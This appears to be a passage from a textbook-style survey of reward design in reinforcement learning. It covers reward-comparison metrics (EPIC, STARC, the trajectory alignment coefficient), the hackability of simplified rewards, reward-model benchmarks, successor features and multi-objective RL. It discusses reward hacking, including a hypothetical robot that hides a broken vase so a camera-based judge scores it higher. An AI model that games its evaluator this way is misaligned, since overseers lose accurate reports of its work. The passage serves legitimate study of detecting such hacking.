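People can also check a reward by ranking whole attempts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of attempts, and the designer works out which attempt in each pair has the higher return. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only under the reward, and Y₀ those that are tied only for the person. The coefficient is

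(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

This is a form of Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. If the household prefers C to B and B to A, its four rules score as follows.

| Version | Same order | Opposite order | Tied only under the reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Undefined (0/0) |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
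| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |

The household could therefore have discovered before training that Version 1 ranks the routes backwards. It would have needed only an opinion about three routes, not a correct reward to compare with. Muslimani and colleagues also proved that rescaling the reward by a positive factor doesn't change the coefficient in tasks without a fixed end. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided the attempts in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

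The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, regardless of how serious it is. In an example by Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would presumably rather leave the car parked. The rankings agree on the other five of the six possible pairs among these four options, so the coefficient is still a respectable 0.67, even though the crash penalty would have to exceed 90 points for the reward to rank the parked car higher.

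The result also depends on which attempts people rank. Suppose the household adds the 3-point noise penalty to Version 1 but forgets the vase, so routes A, B and C return 6, 1 and 2. If it ranks only B and C, the coefficient is 1, even though the robot still breaks the vase. Including route A lowers the coefficient to −0.33. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of attempts, and they took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry-Thirsty, the small food-and-water world where many experts had written faulty rewards, coefficients from 12 attempts were highly correlated with those from 1,200.

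A user study also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 attempts and repeatedly picked one of two rewards. When they could compare only the rewards' formulas, they chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they could also see the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time. The "expert" ranking came from the same measure of success that was later used to evaluate the policies. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking is correct, but a real expert's ranking might contain mistakes.

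When a true reward is available, researchers can check a reward function against it instead of relying on a person's judgment. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares several methods this way, and their scores vary widely between tasks. One method, PEBBLE, scored 0.88 for a simulated cheetah learning to run but 0.35 for a humanoid learning to stand.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, used 500 attempts from each of three tasks: pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving. They found that a language model given an extremely detailed description of the desired reward often produced a reward no better aligned than the one it produced without that description. They collected the attempts while training a policy on the true reward, so a policy trained on a learned reward might find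 behaviour that none of them contains, as the robot did with route A.

### EPIC: distance to a trusted reward

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to measure how different they are, because a change of scale alone can make the difference very large. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) instead introduces a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which is unaffected by scale and potential-based shaping.

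The first step removes the shaping. EPIC replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. Shaping that raises the potential of s′ raises the reward for entering s′ but lowers the average reward for leaving it, and the two changes cancel in this sum. Changes to the potential of s cancel in the same way. The last term removes any constant added to every reward.

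An example house has only two places, the front door and the study. The plain reward for going from the door to the study is 10, and the shaped version uses potentials of −4 at the door and 0 in the study. With γ = 1 and both places equally likely in the random draws, the first step gives the following.

| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
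| Stay at the door | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Door to study | 10 | 14 | 2.5 |
| Study to door | 0 | −4 | 2.5 |
| Stay in the study | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

For the move from door to study, the plain reward averages 0 over moves from the study, 5 over moves from the door and 2.5 overall, so the result is 10 + 0 − 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. With shaping, the averages are −2, 7 and 2.5, and the result is 14 − 2 − 7 − 2.5 = 2.5 again.

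The second step removes the effect of scale. EPIC computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, about 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. Doubling the plain reward doubles every number in the last column but leaves the correlation at 1, so the distance stays at 0. A reward of 10 for staying put in either place converts to 5, −5, −5 and 5, the opposite of the plain reward's pattern, so the distance between them is 1.

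Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies for a trusted reward R_A and a candidate R_B, then the regret of π_B under R_A is at most

16K‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the trusted reward. K is large if either policy often makes moves that are rare in the coverage distribution. With uniform coverage of a finite environment, K can be as large as the square of the number of states times the number of actions. For the 40-state house used earlier to illustrate relative reachability, with four actions, this is 6,400. With γ = 0.9, D and ‖R_A‖₂ are then multiplied by about a million. The formula proves that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it wouldn't reassure anyone about a distance of 0.01.

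An advantage of EPIC is that its coverage distribution can include moves that are impossible in the training environment but may become possible elsewhere. However, checking a reward with EPIC requires a trusted reward to compare it with, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues therefore suggest comparing reward models built by different methods and looking for clusters, since a reward that several methods arrive at is more likely to be right. As with the reward models of Christiano and colleagues, though, the methods may agree only because they share a mistake.

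### STARC: bounds in both directions

Two rewards can be far apart in EPIC distance and still lead to equally good behaviour. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can avoid this in every environment. For example, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good, so no reward can cause regret.

STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of distances developed by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, avoids this problem by taking the environment into account. It removes differences due to shaping and scale, as well as those that average out in that environment. For example, if a door opens on half of all pushes, a reward of 2 when it opens and 0 when it doesn't has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for every push, so STARC treats the two as equivalent.

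One way to remove both shaping and such differences is to use

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the state that follows action a in state s. V is the expected return under R from a given state for some fixed policy, such as moving at random. The designer then divides each converted reward by its size and measures the distance between the two.

Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under the trusted reward R₁ and the candidate R₂, and let d be their STARC distance. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ on the candidate reward, then

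J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d,

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also always some pair of policies, with π₂ at least as good on the candidate, for which the loss is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d, where L is another positive constant. The worst-case regret is therefore small if the distance is small, and only then. Skalse and colleagues proved that any other distance with both properties equals theirs to within constant factors.

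The STARC bound covers every change of policy that doesn't lower the candidate reward, including changes early in training, whereas the original EPIC bound covers only the best policies. The STARC bound also compares the loss with the range of achievable returns. Under Version 3, a loss of only 1 point is the entire difference between the best and worst of the three routes. The EPIC bound compares the loss with the size of the numbers in the reward, which can be much larger than any difference between policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that EPIC cannot give a bound relative to the range of returns.

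Another experiment tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. The choice of how to measure size and distance could have a larger effect than this difference, since one combination reduced the correlation for EPIC's first step to 0.052.

In a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement, the distance between rewards could only be estimated by sampling. The true reward and a shaped copy of it should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, wrong target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, so they could help a designer choose between candidates, but a designer with a single candidate at 0.90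 could not tell whether it was perfect or faulty.

### Why almost any simplified reward can be hacked

Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero only if they rank all policies identically. A designer might settle for less, namely a training reward that leaves out details but never increases when the true reward falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards unhackable if no two policies π and π′ exist for which

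J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

One reward may tie policies that the other separates, but it may not reverse their order.

Suppose the household's true penalty for the vase is 6 points, one more than in Version 3. Routes A, B and C are then truly worth 0, 1 and 2, while Version 3 gives them 1, 1 and 2. If the robot must always take the same route, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, because Version 3 ties A and B but doesn't reverse the order of any two routes. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can choose routes at random. If it switches from always taking B to taking A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4, its average return on Version 3 rises from 1 to 1.25, while its true average return falls from 1 to 0.5.

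Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open set, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank all the policies in it identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same return. Roughly, a set contains an open set if it includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that one's. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. Excluding poor policies doesn't avoid the result, because the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return also meets the condition, as does the set of almost deterministic policies.

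A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore has a single direction of change in these frequencies that increases return fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, then wherever the frequencies can change freely, some small change raises the return under one and lowers it under the other.

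The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If at least two of the policies lead to different behaviour, every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without tying them all. But a designer's simplification may not be one of them. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a person values three clean rooms equally. A cleaning robot can safely work with a reward for only the attic and the bedroom, but not with one for only the attic, because it would then prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms. Some infinite sets of policies that contain no open set allow useful unhackable pairs and others don't, and Skalse and colleagues did not find a general rule for which do. They also considered only finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current step.

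Training on a hackable reward can still go well. A robot trained to the end on Version 3, for example, correctly takes route C. The definition of hackability also counts policies that score low on the training reward but are excellent under the true reward, and training would rarely find these. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability clearly too restrictive as a definition of a reasonable training reward. Nearly every draft would fail the test, so a designer learns very little from a failure. Measuring how closely the training reward agrees with the true one is more useful. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before anyone relies on it.

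### A short trial of optimisation

The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward for a while and watch what it does. Unlike a held-out test, this shows some of the behaviour that optimising the reward produces. But a bad result may come from the learning algorithm rather than the reward, since Booth and colleagues found that a reward can work well with one algorithm and badly with another.

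An agent can also do well in a trial when its reward function is wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that prefers A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. Similarly, a trial of Version 3 ends on route C and doesn't show that the reward gives the other two routes the same value.

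Another problem with a short trial is that it tests a weak learner. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved that, under certain conditions in complex environments, optimising almost any fixed reward that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour is safe. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software of a power grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get even one change accepted, so it could hardly cause a disaster. How often real tasks meet these conditions is open to dispute, but where they do, a harmless trial mainly shows that the agent isn't yet good enough to do damage.

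For language models, best-of-n sampling can test a reward model without training the policy, because it only uses the reward model to select answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark also gave larger best-of-n gains in programming and mathematics. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) shows that such a test can miss problems that appear in training. Some reward models were built from a different starting model than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. They did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind when the policy trained on them with PPO. Even among reward models that matched the policy, the benchmark score was a poor guide to results after training. Six of them scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

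### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

More recent results also suggest that accuracy is a weak guide. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains that ranking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although some do no harm to policy-gradient training and others help it. The paper instead weights mistakes by their likely harm. The weighted scores usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy across three families of language models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

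*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies. A score that also considered whether the reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.947 on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO. In all three papers, the best measure was the one the paper introduced, so these improvements need independent confirmation. The finding that plain accuracy is a weak predictor is better established, since several groups have reported it.

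Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a reward model's confidence is justified. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it predicts an 80% chance of being right. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration for reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but not reliably enough for one score to replace the other.

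### Two fields with the same problem

Researchers who build metrics for generated text have worked on many of these questions for years. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Sebastian Gehrmann argues that they and the people who build reward models mostly overlook each other's work. He sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for terms typical of each field. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Keyword searches misclassify some papers, but a second analysis based on publication venues also found the fields largely separate.

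To show the drawback of this, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a recent benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick which of two translations human raters scored higher, so guessing would be right half the time. He compared CometKiwi's accuracy with that of the two best models already tested there.

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
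|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |

The small metric matched or beat much larger models when the output was German or Chinese, but did clearly worse when the output was English. The benchmark paper had concluded that hard translations needed more sophisticated reward models, but it had not tested a translation metric, and a suitable one already existed for two of the four directions.

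Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods for collecting judgements, handling ties and testing calibration. He also cites a finding that pessimistic scores predict how a trained policy performs better than averages do, which makes sense if training finds a reward model's weak points. But he opposes merging the two kinds of instrument, mainly because of Goodhart's law. A model of human preferences may be accurate on common cases and wrong on rare ones, and optimisation can exploit those errors. If the same model then scores the result, it will make the same errors again. He also fears that a few shared benchmarks would come to determine what everyone optimises.

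Checking a reward function against a second measure helps only if the two make different mistakes. In another of Gehrmann's experiments, language models judged whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than human raters did (73%), yet both did worse than a metric trained specifically for the task. A team that trained on one of these judges and checked the result with the other could easily mistake agreement caused by a shared bias for confirmation.

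## Training before the objective is known

A household that expects to change the reward rule for its robot can retrain the robot after every change, or it can let the robot learn about the house first and give it the rule later. The early learning helps only with rewards that it happens to cover. Since nobody can check a reward that doesn't exist yet, any score for such a robot is an average over rewards that the testers chose.

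### Exploring without a reward

Standard methods may need new data each time a designer revises the reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts without a reward and records what each action led to. In the planning phase, it receives a reward, which may be chosen to be difficult, and must compute a good policy from its records without acting again.

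To explore, the agent makes up a temporary reward for each state and each step of an attempt, worth 1 if it is in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary algorithm learns policies that earn each reward. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records the results. From the records it estimates how likely each action is to lead to each next state. It can ignore states that every policy reaches very rarely or never, because they hardly affect any policy's return. A high return in this phase shows that the agent can reach a state, but doesn't show whether reaching it is useful.

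Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an attempt, with every reward between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues proved that after about H⁵S²A/ε² attempts, the agent can with high probability compute a policy within ε of the best for any number of later rewards. This count ignores constants, logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. No algorithm can guarantee the same result with fewer than about H²S²A/ε² attempts. When the reward is known in advance, about H²SA/ε² attempts are enough.

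Not knowing the reward therefore multiplies the necessary number of attempts by at least about S, because the agent has to estimate the probability of each possible outcome of an action instead of only how good the outcome is on average. For the house with 40 states, the factor is 40, so a household that knows its rule will be one of three versions would need fewer attempts if it trained the robot separately for each version. These figures describe the worst case. In a house where every action has a predictable result, the robot only has to try each action once in each state.

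The limit on the size of rewards also affects how many attempts the robot needs. Suppose the household later adds a penalty for starting a fire, 100 times larger than any other reward. To keep all the values between 0 and 1, it has to shrink the other rewards by a factor of 100. The robot then needs an ε 100 times smaller to deliver parcels as well as before, which takes 10,000 times as many attempts.

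*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the two phases from environments whose states are listed in a table to environments described by a limited number of features.

### Storing counts instead of scores

A robot can also prepare by storing what happens on each route instead of the reward for taking it. The table shows the counts for one delivery and the returns calculated from them.

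| Route | Deliveries | Steps | Vases | Noises | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each version of the rule is a list of weights for the four counts. Version 3 has the weights 10, −1, −5 and −3, so route B returns 10 − 6 − 0 − 3 = 1. When the household changes the weights, the robot recalculates three sums and switches routes without any training. People can use the same counts to re-score old trips.

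The general name for such counts is successor features, which *Predictive representations* (2024) credits to Barreto and colleagues in 2017. If φ(s) is a list of features of state s and w a list of weights, the reward is φ(s)·w. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted feature counts it can expect,

ψ^π(s) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + ⋯],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s. The expected return is then ψ^π(s)·w for any weights.

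Most environments allow too many policies to list. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) describes a network that learns successor features for a whole family of policies, one for each set of weights on the features. When a reward is given, linear regression finds the weights that fit it best, and the agent follows the policy for those weights. Researchers call this zero-shot because it involves no further training or planning. The policy is optimal if the successor features are exact and the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

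Whether a new reward can be written as a weighted sum of the features depends on which features are chosen. Touati and colleagues found that an agent whose features were its coordinates x and y could not learn to reach arbitrary places in a maze. A reward of the form ax + by always increases in one direction, so it can't describe a goal in the middle. On a ring of squares, two well-chosen features, a sine and a cosine of the position, are enough to reach any square, rather than a separate feature for each one.

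Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, identified one set of features that is best for three assumed families of rewards: a single random goal, random values everywhere, and a few random rewards at scattered places. The result assumes policies that stay close to a reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features. The features also may not suit a household whose rewards always concern vases. Ollivier also showed that a common training error, averaged over later tasks, depends only on the number of independent features, so a low value can't show that the features are good.

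### Forward-backward representations

With successor features, someone has to choose the features or a separate method for learning them. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removes this step. Its method starts from the successor measure M of a policy, a table of the discounted time the agent will spend on each state and action, given where it starts. Multiplying these times by the rewards r and adding up the products gives the policy's Q-values, so Q = Mr.

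The method approximates this huge table by a product, M ≈ FᵀB. The forward part F describes where a policy will go from a state, and the backward part B describes how the agent can get to one. Both use lists of d numbers. This gives

Q = Mr ≈ FᵀBr = Fᵀz, with z = Br.

A list of d numbers, z, now represents the whole reward function and also labels a policy. The policy labelled z always takes the action with the highest Fᵀz. If the approximation is exact, this action also has the highest Q-value under that policy, and a policy that takes its own highest-valued action in every state is optimal.

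In practice, the agent computes z by averaging the product of the reward and B over recorded states and actions. A designer can also set z directly. To send the robot to the study while avoiding the vase, the household could set z to B for the study minus a multiple of B for the vase's square.

The method's d numbers can hold only limited information about a reward, even though the method appears to assume nothing about it. The house has 40 states and four actions, so a reward can assign different values to 160 state-action pairs. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of such pairs. With a smaller d, the errors in the Q-values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Touati and Ollivier had already noted that the method treats a reward uncorrelated with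 B as zero. In their experiments, the compression preserved long-range behaviour but blurred local details. A robot with this fault might head for the study correctly but fail to distinguish the vase's square from the next one.

Designers can use d more efficiently if they know what the reward will depend on. Touati and Ollivier trained B only on the agent's position in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent could then pursue any reward that depended on position, including ones that aren't weighted sums of the coordinates. But a robot trained only on its own position could not act on a reward for keeping the vase whole, because its position doesn't show whether the vase is broken.

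### What the zero-shot tests measure

Touati and colleagues tested the forward-backward method and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks, such as making a simulated walker run or flip. The agents trained on records without rewards and then received 10,000 sample rewards for each task, except in the maze tasks, where they received the goal instead. The forward-backward method averaged 81% of the score of an ordinary algorithm trained on the same records with the task's rewards. Successor features built from the graph Laplacian, which change slowly as the agent moves, came second with 74%.

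Later systems are larger. *BFM-Zero* (2025) uses a version of the forward-backward method to train a humanoid controller in simulation, and the controller can then take a reward as its instruction. Training also keeps the controller's movements close to motion-capture recordings of people, which presumably helps more with rewards for ordinary human movements than with rewards for unusual ones. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines this type of system, a behavioural foundation model, as one that covers "a broad family of reward functions" in a fixed environment. The breadth of that family depends on the features and the training data.

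Zheng and colleagues identified a possible weakness in the forward-backward method: F and the policy depend on each other, so both keep changing during training. In a test environment with three states, the method had not settled on a correct answer after 100,000 updates. Their variant, one-step FB, learns the successor measure of only the fixed policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once. It converged in the same environment within 40,000 updates, but one improvement may not be enough to find the best policy.

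They then compared seven methods in ten domains, with four or five tasks in each. They programmed all the methods from scratch because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks. The methods rank very differently on the two benchmark suites when their scores are averaged over the eight domains in which the agent observes the state directly instead of through images.

| Method | ExORL: three walking bodies and an arm | OGBench: reaching goals |
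|---|---|---|
| One-step FB | 356 | 13.0 |
| ICVF | 344 | 18.3 |
| Forward-backward | 232 | 12.3 |
| HILP | 220 | 25.5 |

The top-ranked method depends on the benchmark. Of the seven methods, one-step FB ranks first on ExORL and fourth on OGBench, while HILP ranks fifth on ExORL and first on OGBench. Zheng and colleagues suggest that OGBench suits HILP and ICVF because these methods explicitly learn distances to goals. The suites also differ in their environments and data, so the rewards may not fully explain the change in ranking.

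The size of the average gain also depends on how it is calculated. Zheng and colleagues report that one-step FB improves on the original method by an average of 24% in their abstract and by a factor of 1.4 in their results. Adding up the scores in all ten domains gives a gain of 50%, nearly all of it from the simulated quadruped and cheetah. One-step FB did worse than the original in two domains.

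Rankings can also change when the tasks are similar. Laplacian features came second in the 2022 test but had the lowest ExORL average of the seven methods in the newer comparison, even though three of the four simulated bodies in that average had also appeared in the 2022 test. Differences in data and programming evidently matter too.

Test results also depend on how much information the agent gets about the new reward. *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) examines how the number of labelled samples affects an agent's estimate of the reward, and whether a blurred estimate near the goal explains why some agents get stuck. An agent that scores well with 10,000 labelled samples could do much worse if a person had to supply each one.

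### Keeping more than one policy

Multi-objective reinforcement learning also leaves the weights open. It keeps the reward as a vector, with one number per objective, and looks for a set of policies instead of one. A coverage set contains at least one best policy for every weighting that people might choose. For the three versions of the household's rule, the coverage set consists of routes A, B and C. A fourth route that took ten steps and broke the vase would never be worth keeping, since A also breaks the vase but takes fewer steps.

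Suppose the household thinks the three versions are equally likely and will tell the robot which one applies before each trip. The robot then takes the best route it has kept.

| Routes kept | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3.67 |
| B and C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

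If the robot has to commit to a single route now, it should choose B and earn 3 points on average. If it keeps all three and chooses once it knows the version, it earns 4. Keeping the choice open is worth 1 point per trip, provided the household announces the version in time.

This approach usually assumes that people will combine the objectives in a weighted sum. Suppose a fifth route takes seven steps and makes 0.6 times as much noise as B. If the penalty for each step is 1 point, this route beats B only when the penalty for B's noise is more than 2.5 points, and it beats C only when that penalty is less than about 1.67. No weighting makes it the best route, so a coverage set for weighted sums leaves it out. But the household would need this route if it forbade noise above 0.6 times B's level and wanted the shortest route that complied without breaking the vase.

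A designer could use a richer way of stating objectives. But Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them, including multi-objective reinforcement learning, and argued that none is both widely expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

### Scoring a set of policies

The averages in the last table are examples of expected utility. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines this for a set of policies 𝓕 as

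EU(𝓕) = E_w[max w·v],

where the maximum covers the return vectors v of the policies in 𝓕, and the average covers the weights w that people might choose. It suits a household that can say roughly how likely each rule is.

Changing the likelihoods of the versions can reverse the ranking of two robots. With equally likely versions, a robot that keeps A and B scores 3.67, and one that keeps B and C scores 3.33. If Version 3 has a 60% chance and the others 20% each, the scores become 2.6 and 2.8, although neither robot has learned or forgotten anything. A robot that keeps all three still makes the best possible choice under every version, but its score also falls, from 4 to 3.2.

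The formula assumes that the agent always picks the right policy from its set. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead scores the policy the agent actually follows when given each weighting. If a robot has learned all three routes but takes C when told to follow Version 2, its score on this measure is 3.33, while the formula still gives 4. This measure is better for judging how the robot will perform in use because it includes the robot's mistakes.

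When nobody knows which weights are likely, researchers often use hypervolume, the volume of the region of possible results that the set improves on. To calculate it, they choose a poor result as a reference point. Every route delivers the parcel, so only steps, vases and noises matter, and the reference point in this example is 10 steps, 2 vases and 2 noises. Route A improves on it by 6 steps, 1 vase and 2 noises, which gives a box with a volume of 6 × 1 × 2 = 12. Route B's box has a volume of 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. The boxes overlap in a volume of 4, so the two routes together have a hypervolume of 12 + 8 − 4 = 16, compared with 12 for routes B and C.

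If the reference point has 20 steps instead of 10, A and B score 46 while B and C score 52, which reverses their ranking. Hypervolumes are therefore comparable only when they use the same reference point, and even then they may not reflect what users care about. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) warns that an increase in hypervolume need not mean much for expected utility. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that, with many objectives, adding or removing a single policy can change the hypervolume drastically. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls hypervolume inapplicable when users are known to combine objectives with weighted sums. It is more useful for comparing how broadly different algorithms have searched for trade-offs.

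The two 2022 papers use the ε-indicator to give a worst-case guarantee. It compares a set of policies with the Pareto front, the policies that no other policy can improve on in one respect without being worse in another. For each policy on the front, it measures the largest amount by which the closest policy in the set falls behind on any objective. The indicator is the highest of these amounts. With the three original routes as the front, it is 1 for A and B, because A breaks one more vase than the missing route C. It is 2 for B and C, because B takes two more steps than the missing route A. The indicator needs no probabilities, but in these units an extra step counts as much as a broken vase.

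### Objectives outside the records

A robot can score high on all of these measures and still be unprepared for the objective that matters. Suppose it has recorded deliveries, steps and vases but not noises. By those counts, B differs from C only in being faster, so a robot that keeps only the routes that could be best discards C. Its expected utility still looks perfect for every rule it can express.

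The household then announces Version 3 by giving the robot sample rewards from one trip on each route. Of the 18 steps in these trips, three complete deliveries, one breaks the vase, one makes the noise and 13 are ordinary. The regression has no feature for noise, so it treats the noisy step as an ordinary one and spreads the 3-point noise penalty over all 14. This raises the estimated penalty per step from 1 point to about 1.21. The robot's estimated returns are now about 0.6 from A, 2.9 from B and 0.5 from C. It would therefore take B even if it had kept C, but B actually earns it only 1.

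More samples of the same kind would not help, because the features lack the needed information. A large regression error would be a useful warning of this problem, but a small one would not rule it out.

The robot would have been better prepared if it had recorded positions instead of named harms. It could then act on a penalty for the square beside the bedroom, even though nobody had thought of noise when it explored the house. Reward-free exploration also covers this penalty, because the penalty depends only on a state the robot recorded. But if the door on route C is locked, the stored predictions for that route are wrong whatever the reward, because successor features describe one environment. If noise only matters when someone is asleep, the robot also needs to record who is in the bedroom.

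## Using a second judge to tell improvement from reward hacking

Since some policy can exploit almost any simplified reward, the training score can rise without the system doing the job better. Engineers therefore often train on one judge's scores and periodically score the same behaviour with a second judge that isn't used in training. Most recent work of this kind uses language models to judge long answers written by other language models.

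### Scoring with a rubric

Long answers rarely have one correct version, so the judge usually works through a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the question. Desirable properties have positive weights and undesirable ones have negative weights. For each criterion k, with weight wₖ, the judge records gₖ = 1 if the answer meets it and gₖ = 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

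R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|,

where Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ covers those with negative weights, and the sum at the bottom covers all of them. An answer earns the weight of each desirable property it has and each undesirable one it avoids. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The household could score its delivery robot this way, with weights of 5 for a parcel that reaches the study, 3 for an intact vase and −2 for noise by the bedroom. On route A, the robot delivers the parcel and avoids the noise but breaks the vase, so it earns 5 + 2 = 7 points out of 10, a score of 0.7. Route B scores 0.8 and route C scores 1. A robot that never leaves the front door scores 0.5, because it breaks nothing and makes no noise.

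HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses a different formula, which subtracts points for undesirable properties and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. Under this formula, route A would score 5/8 = 0.625 and the idle robot 3/8 = 0.375. When Mahmoud and colleagues scored one untrained model's answers both ways, they got 0.212 and 0.474. Rubric scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

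### Two judges, two curves

Even a good rubric needs a judge who applies it correctly. Suppose the training judge sees only a photo of the hall, while the reference judge is a person who inspects the vase. The robot switches from route B to a version of route A in which the pieces of the broken vase land behind a cabinet. The training judge now marks all three criteria as met, so the score it gives rises from 0.8 to 1, while the reference judge's score falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

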